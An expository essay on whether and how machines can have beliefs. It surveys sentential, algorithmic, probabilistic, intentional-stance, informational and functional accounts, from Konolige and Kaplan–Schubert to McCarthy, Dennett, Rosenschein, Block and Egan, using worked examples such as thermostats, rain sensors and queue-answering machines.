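bel(B, R) = {p : B ⊢ p using R}

Let B contain a, "if a then b", not-d and "if c then d", and let R contain only modus ponens, the rule for inferring q from p and "if p then q". The rule applies to the first two sentences and yields b. It cannot apply to "if c then d", because the agent doesn't have c. Inferring not-c requires modus tollens, the rule for inferring not-p from "if p then q" and not-q. So the agent believes b but doesn't believe not-c, whereas an omniscient agent believes both.

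The result depends on the form in which the agent stores its information. "If the lights are off, the school is closed" is logically equivalent to "if the school is open, the lights are on". An agent that stored the first conditional and learned that the lights are off could infer by modus ponens that the school is closed, but an agent that stored the second could not do so by modus ponens alone. A possible-worlds account cannot distinguish the two agents, because the conditionals are true in the same worlds. Many standard systems of logic need no rule of inference other than modus ponens because they also have logical axioms, one of which can turn the second conditional into the first.

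Konolige distinguishes several reasons why an agent might miss a consequence of its beliefs. Chess players have all the necessary rules but not enough time. A pupil who never learnt to subtract the same quantity from both sides cannot solve x + a = b for x, even with unlimited time. An agent may also wrongly set aside a relevant belief to avoid searching through thousands of irrelevant ones.

He represents all three as gaps in the rules. For example, a chess player that looks only a few moves ahead has rules that apply only to positions near the start of the game tree. This works when the limit applies to each line of reasoning separately. It is only approximate for an agent that stops after a thousand steps in total, because the belief set contains everything the rules would ever yield. If such an agent has modus ponens as a rule and stores a and a chain of a million conditionals leading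 from a to z, the model implies that it believes z.

The deduction model includes the omniscient agent as a special case, because with complete rules it gives the same results as a possible-worlds logic. It also handles contradictions better. An agent that has both a and not-a in its base, and modus ponens as its only rule, does not come to believe every sentence. A prover for Robinson arithmetic also fits the model, with the axioms as its base beliefs and the theorems as its belief set, so it already counts as believing theorems that it will not print for a billion years.

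Konolige left aside how agents revise their beliefs. Adding a sentence to the base can only enlarge the belief set, but people often respond to an unwelcome conclusion by giving up a premise. Someone who believes a and "if a then b", and then sees that b is false, will probably doubt one of the two. Modus ponens shows that b follows from these beliefs, but it doesn't determine what the agent should do about it. Doyle (1991), in *The Foundations of Psychology*, warns against confusing entailment and proof, which belong to logic, with argument and thinking, which belong to psychology.

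### ASK and TELL

John McCarthy had already compared two ways of describing a mind in his note *Are Beliefs an Epi-Phenomenon?* (1972). The stimulus-response view treats the brain as a black box that receives inputs and emits outputs, while the other view gives the concept of belief a basic role. Kaplan and Schubert's model combines the two by defining belief in terms of the inputs and outputs of a particular component of the agent.

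Kaplan and Schubert begin from ordinary usage. Most people can say at once whether Copenhagen is north of Rome and whether 12 is prime, and will say they knew the answers all along, even if they had never considered the questions. Most would have to work out whether 97 is prime, and would say that they know it now. Kaplan and Schubert therefore count a person as believing whatever they can see is true without conscious effort. This account allows beliefs to be stored as sentences but doesn't require it.

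In their model each agent has a belief machine, which has a set of possible states, an initial state S₀ and two computable functions:

- ASK(S, p) returns "yes" or "no", according to whether an agent whose machine is in state S believes the sentence p.
- TELL(S, p) returns the state that the machine enters when it receives p as new information. In that state it may or may not believe p.

The machine can store information in any form, including diagrams and algorithms, but ASK must return an answer in a finite time. Theoremhood in Robinson arithmetic is undecidable, so no belief machine can believe exactly its theorems. A prover can list those theorems, so they can form a belief set in Konolige's model. Kaplan and Schubert regard the agents that exist only in his model as mathematical constructions that no actual program implements. That is fair if a program has to answer every question about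 its beliefs, but a program that only has to list its beliefs one after another can implement a prover.

A simple belief machine could store the four sentences about the bus and the school and use modus ponens only when someone asks a question. Given the query b, it looks for a stored conditional that ends in b, finds "if a then b", then queries a, finds it in storage, and returns "yes". Given not-c, it finds neither that sentence nor a conditional ending in it, and returns "no". It has the same beliefs about these matters as Konolige's agent, but it never stores b, which makes its beliefs easier to revise. If the machine later learns not-a and discards a, it will return "no" for b without having to find and delete b.

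Kaplan and Schubert's own example machine stores sentences as clauses, which are lists of alternatives. It stores "if a then b" as "not-a or b". ASK returns "yes" if each clause of the query is guaranteed by some single stored clause. So the machine accepts "a or c" if it has stored a, but it cannot combine clauses. It therefore fails the test of Fido the terrier, which requires two stored clauses. Kaplan and Schubert offer the machine only as an illustration, and it is interesting mainly for how it revises beliefs.

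| Model | b | not-c | a or c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible worlds | believed | believed | believed |
| Levesque's explicit belief | not believed | not believed | believed |
| Konolige's model with modus ponens alone | believed | not believed | not believed |
| Kaplan and Schubert's example machine | not believed | not believed | believed |

When the example machine receives a sentence that contradicts its beliefs, it gives up older information in favour of newer. Suppose it receives "The shop is open" on Monday, "The shop has bread" on Tuesday, and on Wednesday a sentence saying that these are not both true. It discards Monday's sentence and keeps the other two. The policy is crude, but it lets the machine withdraw a refuted claim, which a plain prover never does.

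Another advantage of treating belief as a function is that one agent can work out another's beliefs by running the function itself. If Mary believes that the sky is dark and that there is thunder, an observer can give these sentences to a fresh copy of the machine and ask whether it will rain. If the copy returns "yes", the observer concludes that Mary expects rain. Kaplan and Schubert prove that this method never leads to a false conclusion if everyone has the same type of machine and the machine meets three conditions:

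1. Telling the machine something it already believes does not change what it believes.
2. Whatever the machine believes in a given state, it could have come to believe by receiving a finite list of sentences, accepting each and giving up nothing along the way.
3. The order of sentences accepted in this way makes no difference.

The method can fail if agents notice what they don't believe. Suppose the machine returns "yes" to "I do not believe that the bridge is closed" whenever it would return "no" to "the bridge is closed". The observer's copy has been given only the dark sky and the thunder, so it returns "yes" to the first sentence. The observer infers that Mary believes she doesn't believe the bridge is closed, but Mary may have heard about the closure on the radio. This machine breaks the second condition because it believes "I do not believe that the bridge is closed" in its initial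 state and has to give up that belief when it learns of the closure.

In 1994, Joseph Halpern, Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi proposed a similar model called algorithmic knowledge. An agent in this model has some information and an algorithm, and knows whatever the algorithm can verify from that information. Kaplan and Schubert compare the algorithm to their ASK and note that the model has no counterpart to TELL.

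The algorithmic model can distinguish two agents who have the same information. Suppose both read the number 8,051 and look for its factors. One tries every divisor up to 50, finds none and gives no verdict. The other keeps going and finds that 83 × 97 = 8,051. On a possible-worlds account, both knew this as soon as they read the number, but in the algorithmic model only the second agent knows it. If the first had answered "prime", it would have had a false belief, so an algorithm's answers count as knowledge only if the algorithm is reliable as well as quick.

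### Degrees of belief

In all these models an agent either believes a sentence or does not. Konolige suggests that an agent could represent uncertainty by storing sentences such as "P is true with probability 1/2". But this gives the agent a full belief about a probability, whereas someone who is unsure about P may have no beliefs about probabilities. The usual alternative is to describe the agent as having a credence function, which takes a proposition and returns a number from 0 to 1.

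An agent's credences have to be consistent with each other. An agent with a credence of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain would regard 60p as a fair price both for a bet that pays £1 if it rains and for one that pays £1 if it doesn't. Buying both would cost £1.20 and return £1 whatever the weather. The rules of probability exclude such combinations. They also provide the standard method of updating, in which an agent that learns E sets its new credence in H to its earlier credence in "H and E" divided by its earlier credence in E.

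Suppose someone is thinking of a whole number close to 8,000. About 11 per cent of numbers of that size are prime, so a reasonable credence that this one is prime is 0.11. Learning that it is divisible by neither 2 nor 5, which is true of 40 per cent of numbers, should raise this to 0.11 ÷ 0.4, or about 0.28. Learning that it is not divisible by 3 either, which is true of two-thirds of the numbers that are left, should raise it to about 0.42.

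Then the person reveals that the number is 8,051. Arithmetic implies that 8,051 is not prime, and a probability function assigns 1 to every consequence of what is certain. The credence that the number is prime must therefore drop to 0 at once, even if nobody has found the factors. This is logical omniscience again, applied to degrees of belief. A careful person who has not yet done the division would stay at about 0.42, which is a mistake under the standard theory.

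In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues proposed logical induction, a theory of credences for agents that have not finished calculating. It uses both a prover and a function. The prover lists theorems day by day. Each day a second program sets a price between 0 and 1 for sentences in the same language, including many that the prover has not listed. A share in a sentence pays £1 if the sentence is true, and the share's price is the program's credence in that sentence.

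Imaginary traders then try to make money from these prices. Each trader is a fairly fast program that uses the prices to choose what to buy or sell. Its holdings are valued under every assignment of truth and falsity to sentences that is consistent with the theorems listed so far. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. The prices satisfy the theory's criterion if no such trader exploits them.

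If a sentence kept a price of 50p after the prover had listed it as a theorem, a trader could buy one share every day and gain 50p each time without risk. The price must therefore approach £1. A trader can also profit before a proof appears. If every sentence of a certain form is eventually proved, a trader that notices the pattern can buy shares in a few of them early and use the proceeds to buy more. To prevent this exploitation, the prices must come to reflect the pattern too, even when each proof is much longer than the last.

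Where there is no usable pattern, the prices reflect frequencies. For example, if no fast program can predict certain remote digits of π better than chance, the price of "this digit is 7" approaches 0.1 further along the series. A sentence that the prover's system neither proves nor refutes, such as the system's Gödel sentence if the system is sound, ends up with a price strictly between 0 and 1. Unlike the Lucas argument, the theory does not require the agent to see whether the Gödel sentence is true.

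Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a program can compute such prices, but theirs is much too slow to be practical. Their guarantees also concern the long run, so they do not imply that the price of "8,051 is prime" will be sensible on any particular day. Still, the theory shows that an agent's degrees of belief about mathematics can be orderly without the agent knowing all the consequences of its axioms.

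### When an answer is a belief

According to these models, a machine can therefore have beliefs even if it only computes functions. The prime tester's output of 1 does not rule out belief, because an engineer could build the tester into a belief machine so that ASK, given a sentence of the form "n is prime", runs the tester on n and returns "yes" if the result is 1. The machine would then count as believing that 17 is prime, although no one had told it so and it did not store that sentence.

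By itself, a primality tester can answer only one kind of question. It cannot take "17 is prime and 17 is odd" as input, use its answer as a premise, or learn anything. A belief machine takes any sentence of its language, and in a well-designed one the answers are related as the sentences' meanings require. For example, it might return "yes" to "p and q" exactly when it returns "yes" to both parts. Taking sentences as input does not guarantee this, since a program that counts the letters in a sentence does the same, and its answers don't depend on whether the sentence is true.

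Kaplan and Schubert describe a function with this property that takes three values, 1 for true, 0 for false and ½ for unknown. The value of not-p is 1 minus the value of p, the value of "p and q" is the lower of the values of p and q, and the value of "p or q" is the higher. If ASK returns "yes" only for the value 1, the machine never believes a contradiction, because p and not-p cannot both have the value 1. They call this machine a complete propositional reasoner, which seems an overstatement. If "it is raining" has the value ½, so does "it is raining or it is not raining", and ASK returns "no" for a logical truth.

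Even a machine whose answers fit together perfectly might not have beliefs. Suppose a program stores the plots of the Sherlock Holmes stories. When it receives "Holmes lives in Baker Street", it stores the sentence, draws conclusions from it, and revises them if a later story contradicts it. The program has an ASK function and a TELL function, and could meet all three of Kaplan and Schubert's conditions. But neither the program nor a robot that uses it has to treat Holmes as a real person. For example, the robot should not go to Baker Street when asked to deliver a parcel to a real detective.

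The missing element is the belief box's connection with action. In Konolige's robots, a planning program queries the store of beliefs and chooses actions based on the answers. ASK must therefore guide the agent's actions as well as its inferences for "yes" to mean that the agent believes the sentence and has not merely supposed it or read it in a novel. Credences need the same connection. A program could print 0.42 beside "8,051 is prime", but the number is a degree of belief only if it affects what the program does, such as which bets it accepts or whether it keeps looking for factors.

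The notion of effort is also harder to apply to machines than to people. A computer can test 97 for primality faster than anyone can recall where Copenhagen is, and neither task takes the computer any conscious effort. Kaplan and Schubert allow an agent to reason outside its belief machine, but count the results as beliefs only after the agent has passed them to TELL. Introspection gives people some idea of where the boundary between the belief machine and other reasoning lies, but an engineer could give a computer new beliefs by moving a subroutine into ASK, without changing anything the computer could work out.

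### Who reads the sentences

All of these models assume that the sentences mean something. Konolige requires the agent's language to have an interpretation, since otherwise nobody could say whether the agent's beliefs were true. But he agrees with Moore and Hendrix that the interpretation isn't in the agent's head. The objection is that the models then describe only how a machine handles symbols, and that whoever reads the symbols supplies the beliefs.

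The dissertation *Computer Thought* (1985) makes a related complaint that artificial intelligence researchers applied words such as "belief" and "desire" to their programs while ignoring philosophical and psychological theories of these states. It also argues that philosophers had consistently misunderstood computation.

The problem affects Kaplan and Schubert's model in practice. Suppose Ann's machine receives the query "Ann believes that it is raining". It should be able to answer by querying itself about whether it is raining, but it works only with symbols and cannot identify "Ann" as the agent it belongs to. Kaplan and Schubert propose a special symbol, "me", that triggers this self-query. The programmer can make the machine treat "me" differently from every other name, but the symbol refers to Ann only because the machine is part of her and guides what she does.

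One can reply that an outside observer does supply the interpretation, but that this doesn't make belief arbitrary. McCarthy showed in his argument about the baby that most schemes for reading symbols fail on new data unless they already contain the message. Cantwell Smith's hypothesis fits this reply because it relies on observers for the propositional reading but requires the structures to have their effects whether or not anyone reads them.

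Doyle argues that a machine can realise a psychological theory only if the theory refers to a suitably narrow range of things. A rule such as "if this memory contains a and 'if a then b', add b" refers only to the machine's own memory, so the machine can make itself conform to it. This explains how a machine can have a certain mental organisation without an observer, but not how the sentence "the bus is late" comes to be about a bus.

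For beliefs of that sort, a more promising reply appeals to the machine's connections with its surroundings. The way a machine handles "and" and "or" is compatible with a reading that swaps their meanings and takes "yes" to mean that the agent denies the sentence. But suppose a robot's rain sensor sends "it is raining" to TELL, and the robot takes an umbrella whenever ASK returns "yes" to that sentence. On this reading, the robot would conclude that it was not raining whenever its sensor got wet, and would take an umbrella for that reason. To keep the reading, one would have to attribute to the robot false beliefs from a faulty sensor and an odd desire to carry umbrellas in dry weather.

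This reply works less well for "17 is prime", because no sensor detects the number 17. The nearest equivalent is counting. Suppose a robot reaches the numeral "17" when it counts 17 chairs, and stops trying to arrange them in several equal rows of more than one chair when ASK returns "yes" to "17 is prime". Then there is some reason to read the sentence in the ordinary way. A prover that only prints theorems has no such connection with chairs or anything else, so its sentences depend more on its readers for their meaning than the robot's do.

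## Whether systems that compute the same function have the same beliefs

Two thermostats can switch a boiler on and off at the same temperatures even though one contains a metal strip that bends as it warms and the other contains a microchip. Neither stores a sentence such as "the room is too cold", so the sentential model gives no reason to think either has a belief. Several philosophers and computer scientists have proposed ways of ascribing beliefs without looking for stored sentences. On some of these proposals, any belief one thermostat has is shared by the other, because they do the same thing.

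### Three beliefs for a thermostat

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) held that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when the ascription expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps someone understand the machine's structure, predict its behavior, or repair it. He thought ascribing beliefs to a thermostat, his simplest case, was legitimate but not very useful, since everyone can understand thermostats without it.

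McCarthy's thermostat turns the heat on when the room is a degree below the setting, turns it off when the room is a degree above, and otherwise leaves the heat as it is. He ascribes to it three possible beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and the goal that the room be OK. He doesn't ascribe to it any belief about whether the heat is on or who won the battle of Waterloo, or any belief that it believes something.

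McCarthy doubted that a single formula could define belief for every machine, so he offered criteria for judging schemes that assign believed sentences to each state of a machine. The beliefs should include some obvious consequences of one another, be reasonably consistent, and change in response to observations. The machine should mostly do what it believes will achieve its goals. If two schemes account equally well for the machine's behavior and changes of state, the one with fewer beliefs is better. A stone therefore has no beliefs, because ascribing them would explain nothing. The sentences are in our language, and McCarthy did not assume that the machine represents them in any form.

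He points out that this set of beliefs stays the same across thermostats that measure and represent temperature in different ways, so a thermostat with a metal strip and one with a microchip have the same beliefs. But his schemes assign beliefs to internal states, and he is wary of defining belief by behaviour alone, because one mental quality can hide another. For example, a person may think someone is thick-headed but be too polite to say so.

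McCarthy found a more useful case in the heating of his own house. The upstairs was too hot, and he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was too cold or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed the water was too cold. Neither was mistaken; a stuck valve had kept a controller from shutting off the hot water. Describing the possible faults as false beliefs let him work out where to look before anyone opened the machinery.

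### The queen that comes out early

Daniel Dennett, who also held that theorem provers depend on interpretation, gave the best-known account of this kind in 1971. He distinguished three ways of predicting what a chess computer will do. From the physical stance, one uses the laws of physics to work out what its circuits will do. From the design stance, one assumes that the program works as its designer intended. From the intentional stance, one treats the computer as a rational agent that wants to win and knows the position, and expects it to make the best move it can find. An opponent usually has to take the intentional stance, because the other two require far too much calculation. Dennett later held that a believer is simply any system whose behaviour one can predict reliably and in detail from this stance.

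He illustrated the view with a complaint he had heard from a chess program's designer that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark is useful to opponents, who can expect to chase the queen around the board. But no stored sentence in the program means "I should get my queen out early". The tendency results from many parts of the program working together.

McCarthy was more cautious about chess programs. Discussing Dennett's 1971 paper, he remarked that such programs have almost no general beliefs about chess and that their beliefs are almost always about particular positions. On this view, the rival program might believe in one game after another that moving its queen is best, without believing anything about queens in general. Jerry Fodor defended stored representations in a similar way. He held that a thinker's thoughts have to be represented, though the rules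 that operate on them may be built in.

This seems the better description of the program. If a coach told a person who believed in bringing the queen out early that it wastes time, the person could give up the belief or argue with the coach. The program can't do either, because it can't reason about its own tendency. McCarthy makes the same distinction for logic. A program can use modus ponens without believing it, since believing it would require being able to express sentences about sentences.

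In 1980 the computer scientist Allen Newell proposed describing agents at what he called the knowledge level, which also leaves out stored sentences. This description covers an agent's goals, possible actions and knowledge, and connects them by a principle of rationality: if an agent knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it will select that action. The agent's knowledge is whatever we must ascribe to it for its behaviour to follow from this principle. Newell thought that symbols inside the agent realise this knowledge, but that many different arrangements of symbols can do so.

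Newell accepted that descriptions at the knowledge level are incomplete. By the principle of rationality, an agent that knows the rules of chess and wants to win should play perfectly, but no program plays perfectly just because it contains the rules. Predicting a program's moves requires knowing how it searches, so two programs with the same knowledge can play differently.

### What a state carries

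Stanley Rosenschein, a computer scientist who designed control systems for robots, dispensed with rationality as well as stored sentences. Rosenschein (1985), in *Formal Theories Of Knowledge In AI and Robotics*, criticised the usual assumption that a machine knows a fact only if it has stored a sentence for it or can derive one. His alternative, the situated-automata approach, defines knowledge by the relation between a machine's states and its surroundings:

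A machine in state s carries the information that P if P holds in every possible situation in which the machine is in s.

Here "possible" means consistent with the laws that govern the machine and its surroundings. For example, a rain sensor might have two states, on and off. If the sensor never fails and rain always wets the ground, three situations are possible.

| Weather | Ground | Sensor |
|---|---|---|
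| raining | wet | on |
| not raining | wet | off |
| not raining | dry | off |

The sensor is on in only one of these situations, so when it is on, it carries the information that it is raining and that the ground is wet. When it is off, it carries the information that it is not raining, but nothing about the ground. The sensor has not inferred that the ground is wet, because it has no rule connecting rain with wet ground and nowhere to store one. It carries information about the ground because rain wets the ground, whether or not the sensor represents that fact.

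Such information can also build up over time. *Rosenschein and Kaelbling*, a 1994 overview of the approach, quotes an example by Rosenschein's colleague Leslie Kaelbling in which wet ground stays wet until the sun comes out. The designer wants an output bit that is on only when the ground is wet. If the machine also has a reliable sun sensor and updates once a second, a simple circuit can do this. The circuit turns the output on if, a second earlier, it was raining or the output was already on, provided that the sun was not out, and turns it off otherwise.

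One can prove that this circuit works by induction. The output starts off, when it makes no claim about the ground. If it comes on at a later time, then a second earlier either it was raining or the output was already on. In both cases the ground was wet, and since the sun was not out, the ground is still wet now. Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1990), in *The Synthesis of Intelligent Real-Time Systems*, give the general construction:

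new state = R(S(M(input) ∩ M(old state)))

M gives the set of situations that the designer associates with an input or a state, and ∩ keeps the situations that belong to both sets. S gives the situations that could follow a moment later. R then returns a state whose associated set includes all of them, so the new state has no content that might be false.

Their program Ruler takes a programmer's description of how the surroundings behave and uses a proof procedure to derive a circuit that will track the chosen facts automatically. A theorem prover does the reasoning in advance, so the function-computing machine it produces never has to reason. In another of their examples, a machine stores the number 14 to represent that a person called Fred is at least 14 years old. If another part of the machine holds 19, the machine combines the two by taking the larger number. If the voting age is 18,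 it can determine that Fred can vote by comparing 19 with 18. An observer could describe these steps as inferences about Fred, but the machine only compares numbers.

In an earlier paper, *The synthesis of digital machines with provable epistemic properties*, Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1986) note that knowledge defined in this way satisfies S5, a standard logic of knowledge, without requiring any stored formulas. In S5, everything an agent knows is true, the agent knows all the consequences of what it knows, and if it doesn't know something, it knows that it doesn't. When the rain sensor is off, for instance, its state carries no information about whether the ground is wet, but it does carry the information that it lacks this information. In *What Can Machines Know?*, Fagin, Halpern and Vardi (1986) describe this notion of knowledge as external. Designers use it to reason about a machine,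 but the machine cannot answer questions based on such knowledge.

As on the possible-worlds accounts of belief, arithmetical truths are included automatically, so even the rain sensor carries the information that 17 is prime, whichever state it is in. An output of 1 from the prime tester carries the more interesting information that the number in its input register is prime, whether the tester uses trial division or Wilson's theorem. So if two machines have the same inputs and outputs, and the same connections to their surroundings, their outputs carry the same information of this kind.

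### No room for error

A state cannot carry false information. Suppose the rain sensor's contacts sometimes corrode and turn it on in dry weather. If this is possible, the sensor can be on when it is not raining, so its being on never carried the information that it was raining, only that it was raining or the contacts had corroded. One can keep the original description only by treating corrosion as impossible, and then the description does not apply to the corroded sensor. Either way, the sensor never carries false information about the rain. This is acceptable in a theory of knowledge, since nobody can know a falsehood, but people can believe falsehoods.

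Rosenschein and Kaelbling report a version that uses probabilities. Suppose that it is raining on 96 of every 100 occasions when the sensor is on. The "on" state then carries the information that rain is 96 per cent likely, which is true even on the four dry occasions. The sensor can have a false belief only if we add that it counts as believing it is raining whenever the probability is above some threshold, such as 90 per cent. Using probabilities also makes it harder to combine information from different parts of a machine. Rain may be very likely given that the ground sensor is wet, but very unlikely given that another sensor shows the lawn sprinkler running. The designers therefore have to specify limits within which a probability will stay when more information comes in.

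The philosopher Fred Dretske allowed for error by appealing to what a state is supposed to do. On his account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, a system represents P if it contains a part whose function is to enter a certain state only when P holds, and that part is in that state. Some marine bacteria contain magnets that align with the Earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere the field points down as well as north, so the magnets guide the bacteria away from the oxygen-rich surface water, which is toxic to them. If someone moved these bacteria to the southern hemisphere, the magnets would guide them towards the surface. The magnets would then misrepresent where the safe water is, because they would be failing at their function.

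Dretske did not think that these bacteria have beliefs. He thought belief required many such systems working together to guide behaviour, some of them learned. But his account of representation already implies that two devices can compute the same function and represent different things. Suppose a factory sells the same circuit both as a rain detector and as a general moisture detector. If a neighbour's hose wets a detector of each kind, the rain detector is wrong and the moisture detector is right.

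### Too many believers

The philosopher John Searle objected to this approach in a 1980 paper, where he quoted McCarthy's claim that machines as simple as thermostats can have beliefs. He argued that any theory of mind has to start from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats do not, so a theory that implies otherwise is false. He also asked what it would take for a piece of metal on the wall to have real beliefs, which can be strong or weak, anxious or secure, rational or superstitious.

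McCarthy had already declined to answer such objections. He ascribed mental qualities one at a time, and did not accept that a machine lacking one must lack them all. That is a reasonable response to the demand for anxious beliefs. But if someone says that Ann believes the room is too cold, her friends learn that she may put on a jumper, close the window, or agree if anyone complains of the cold. The same statement about the thermostat implies only that it will turn on the heating. The two statements share some information, but much less than McCarthy's own condition for legitimacy seems to require.

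Dennett replied by imagining a thermostat that becomes more complicated. An engineer could connect a simple one to a float in a water tank, and the same internal states would then be about the water level instead of the temperature. If the thermostat could also detect people, read a clock, recognise an open window and order fuel, its internal states would suit far fewer other uses. Dennett thought that at some point in this progression it becomes natural to attribute beliefs to the device, but that no single addition creates a believer. This gradual view fits ordinary judgements about animals better than a sharp line would, although it doesn't show that the simple thermostat believes anything.

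Stephen Stich raised a different problem in 1978. He argued that people have many states that contain information and affect what they believe but are not beliefs. Speakers of English, for example, may have internal states that encode its rules of grammar, even though they cannot state those rules. Suppose a linguist comes to believe that if a certain rule is correct, Noam Chomsky's theory is mistaken. If the linguist also believed the rule, they would naturally conclude that the theory is mistaken, but if the rule is only part of their unconscious grammar, they would not. Stich called such states subdoxastic, meaning "below belief". They are inaccessible to consciousness and largely cut off from a person's other inferences.

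The rain sensor's state looks subdoxastic. When the sensor is on, it carries the information that the ground is wet. Suppose the robot containing it learns that the match is off if the ground is wet. The robot will still drive to the match unless an engineer has connected the sensor to whatever processes this news. People also fail to connect what they know, as when a driver who knows about a road closure sets off along the usual route. But someone can remind the driver of the closure, and the driver can then use this belief in any number of other plans, whereas the sensor's state affects only what it is wired to.

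### Two machines and a queue

The views of belief are easier to compare when two machines give the same answers. Suppose four people stand in a queue, with Ann first, then Bob, Carl and Dee. Two machines answer questions such as "Is Ann ahead of Carl?" There are 12 such questions.

One machine, the reasoner, stores three sentences: Ann is ahead of Bob, Bob is ahead of Carl, and Carl is ahead of Dee. It also has the rule that if x is ahead of y and y is ahead of z, then x is ahead of z. It answers "yes" if it can derive the sentence in question and "no" if it cannot. The other machine stores a table of the 12 questions with an answer beside each. Both machines answer all 12 questions correctly.

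Dietrich (1990), in *Computationalism*, discusses a similar pair of machines for multiplication. Given 4 × 7, one adds four sevens, while the other looks up the answer in a table. Dietrich denies that the second machine is a multiplier, even if its table covers every problem the first can handle, because someone had to know the products already to fill in the table. This use of "multiplier" is stricter than one based only on inputs and outputs. Dietrich's two machines realise the same finite function, as do the two queue machines.

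On a representationalist view, the reasoner is a much better candidate for having beliefs about the queue than the table is, because a representation must play the right role, not merely be present. The reasoner uses its sentence "Bob is ahead of Carl" to work out four of its answers. The table contains more sentences, but each entry affects only the answer to its own question.

Dispositionalists have to consider what else the machines would do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists dispositions that go with believing something, including agreeing with it, being surprised if it turns out to be false, accepting what follows from it, and relying on it in one's plans. It describes an imaginary alien called Rudolfo who becomes a tax lawyer and football fan and behaves like a human being. A dispositionalist would say that Rudolfo believes a field goal is worth three points, whatever is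 inside his head. If the queue machines can do nothing but answer the 12 questions, they have the same dispositions, so they have either the same beliefs or none. Since they have so few of the relevant dispositions, it seems more natural to say that they have no beliefs.

Interpretationists can predict the answers of either machine by supposing that it believes the four people are in that order, but the machines make different mistakes when they are altered. If an engineer deletes "Bob is ahead of Carl" from the reasoner, it wrongly answers "no" to four questions, because it can no longer place Ann or Bob ahead of Carl or Dee. If the engineer changes the corresponding entry in the table, only one answer is wrong. Supposing that the machine no longer believes Bob is ahead of Carl therefore predicts the reasoner's mistakes but not the table's. In 1981, the philosopher Gareth Evans suggested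 a similar test for whether speakers tacitly know the rules of their language, based on which sentences they learn to understand together and which they stop understanding together.

### When the queue changes

Suppose both machines are told that Dee has moved to the front. The reasoner needs a revision procedure that removes every sentence about the person who moved, closes the gap, and puts that person ahead of whoever was first. If it only added "Dee is ahead of Ann" to its store, it would have Ann ahead of Bob, Bob ahead of Carl, Carl ahead of Dee and Dee ahead of Ann, and would answer "yes" to all 12 questions. A plain prover has no revision procedure, so its ability to reason is not enough for it to update correctly.

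Six of the table's 12 answers also need to change. A short procedure can do this by setting every answer to "Is Dee ahead of …?" to "yes" and every answer to "Is … ahead of Dee?" to "no". To use this procedure, the machine has to find Dee's name in the questions and treat its two possible positions differently. The machine then uses parts of the entries and no longer treats each question as a single unit.

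The only way to avoid this is to have a separate table for each of the 24 possible orders, and another table showing which order results from each move. When Dee moves to the front, the machine switches tables. It responds correctly to the news without using the parts of any question or rule. But the number of orders grows very quickly with the number of people.

| Machine | Stored for 4 people | Stored for 20 people |
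|---|---|---|
| Reasoner | 3 sentences | 19 sentences |
| List of each person's position | 4 numbers | 20 numbers |
| One table, with a procedure for changing it | 12 answers | 380 answers |
| A separate table for every order | 288 answers | about 9 × 10²⁰ answers |

The list of positions answers a question by comparing two numbers. It is more like a map than a set of sentences, because moving one person changes that person's relation to everyone else without any inference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the same advantage for the view that beliefs are structured like maps, since moving a mountain on a map changes its distance from everything else on the map. It adds that maps are worse at leaving things open. If the only news is that Dee has moved somewhere ahead of Carl, the reasoner can store exactly that, but the list has to give Dee a definite position.

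At the start, the reasoner and the table computed the same function from questions to answers, but not the same function from news and questions to answers, because neither could handle news. A dispositionalist who counts responses to new evidence has a reason to compare machines by this second function, and all four machines listed above compute it. Their states also carry the same information about the queue, in Rosenschein's sense. A representationalist such as Fodor could still deny that the set of 24 tables has beliefs, because its state has no part that stands for Dee. The example gives some support to both sides, since a machine can respond correctly without such parts but then needs an enormous store for even a short queue.

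### A table for every conversation

The philosopher Ned Block used a much larger table to argue that intelligent behaviour is not enough for intelligence. In a 1981 paper, he imagined programmers writing out every sensible conversation that a machine could have in an hour. Each time a person types a message, the machine finds a conversation that starts with everything typed so far and prints the next line. The machine would hold a sensible conversation about anything, but Block thought that it had no more intelligence than a toaster, and that its answers showed only the intelligence of its programmers.

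If Block is right, the same argument works against any view on which giving the right answers is enough for belief. Requiring the machine to respond to new information would not avoid the argument, because the machine can do this as long as the information arrives in the conversation. If the person types that the museum has closed, the machine moves to a part of the table in which the museum is closed, just as the queue machine switches to another order.

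Defenders of such views often reply that no one could build the machine. Suppose the conversation has 100 turns and the person could type any of 1,000 sensible messages at each turn. The table would then need 10³⁰⁰ branches, but the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block answered that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is. This is a good answer to the claim that intelligence consists in giving sensible replies. It does not affect the weaker claim that sensible replies are good evidence of something more than a table, since any real machine that could keep up such a conversation would have to store its information more compactly.

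An interpretationist can also appeal to the errors a system makes when it is damaged. If someone damages one entry in Block's table, the machine goes wrong at one point in one conversation but still answers the same question correctly in every other conversation. Attributing a false belief to the machine would not help anyone predict this. An interpretationist who counts such cases will say that Block's machine lacks the beliefs its answers suggest, even though its actual answers are perfect, but can no longer hold that only a system's undamaged behaviour matters.

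### Mathematics with a gloss

The philosopher Frances Egan gives more weight to the function a system computes than any of these views do. She holds that a computational theory of a mental capacity specifies the mathematical function a mechanism computes, and that ordinary descriptions of what the mechanism represents are a gloss. Theorists add this gloss to connect the mathematics with the capacity they want to explain.

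One of her main examples is David Marr's theory of how the visual system detects edges. In a simplified version, the mechanism receives a row of light intensities, say 2, 2, 2, 8, 8, 8. The differences between neighbouring numbers are 0, 0, 6, 0, 0, and the differences between those are 0, 6, −6, 0. The change from positive to negative marks where the light suddenly becomes brighter. In the gloss, the mechanism represents an edge there. If the same mechanism were part of an ear and the numbers were levels of loudness, then in the gloss it would represent the start of a noise. Egan holds that the computational theory would be the same in both cases.

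Dietrich similarly separates computationalism, the hypothesis that thinking is computing functions, from cognitivism, which adds that these functions take propositions as inputs and return propositions rationally related to them. If thinking turned out to consist of operations on lists of numbers, cognitivism would be false but computationalism could still be true. Egan's examples come mostly from perception and motor control, where nobody supposes that a person believes each intermediate result. If her account extends to beliefs, two systems that compute the same function share everything the computational theory attributes to them, but whether they have the same beliefs depends on the gloss.

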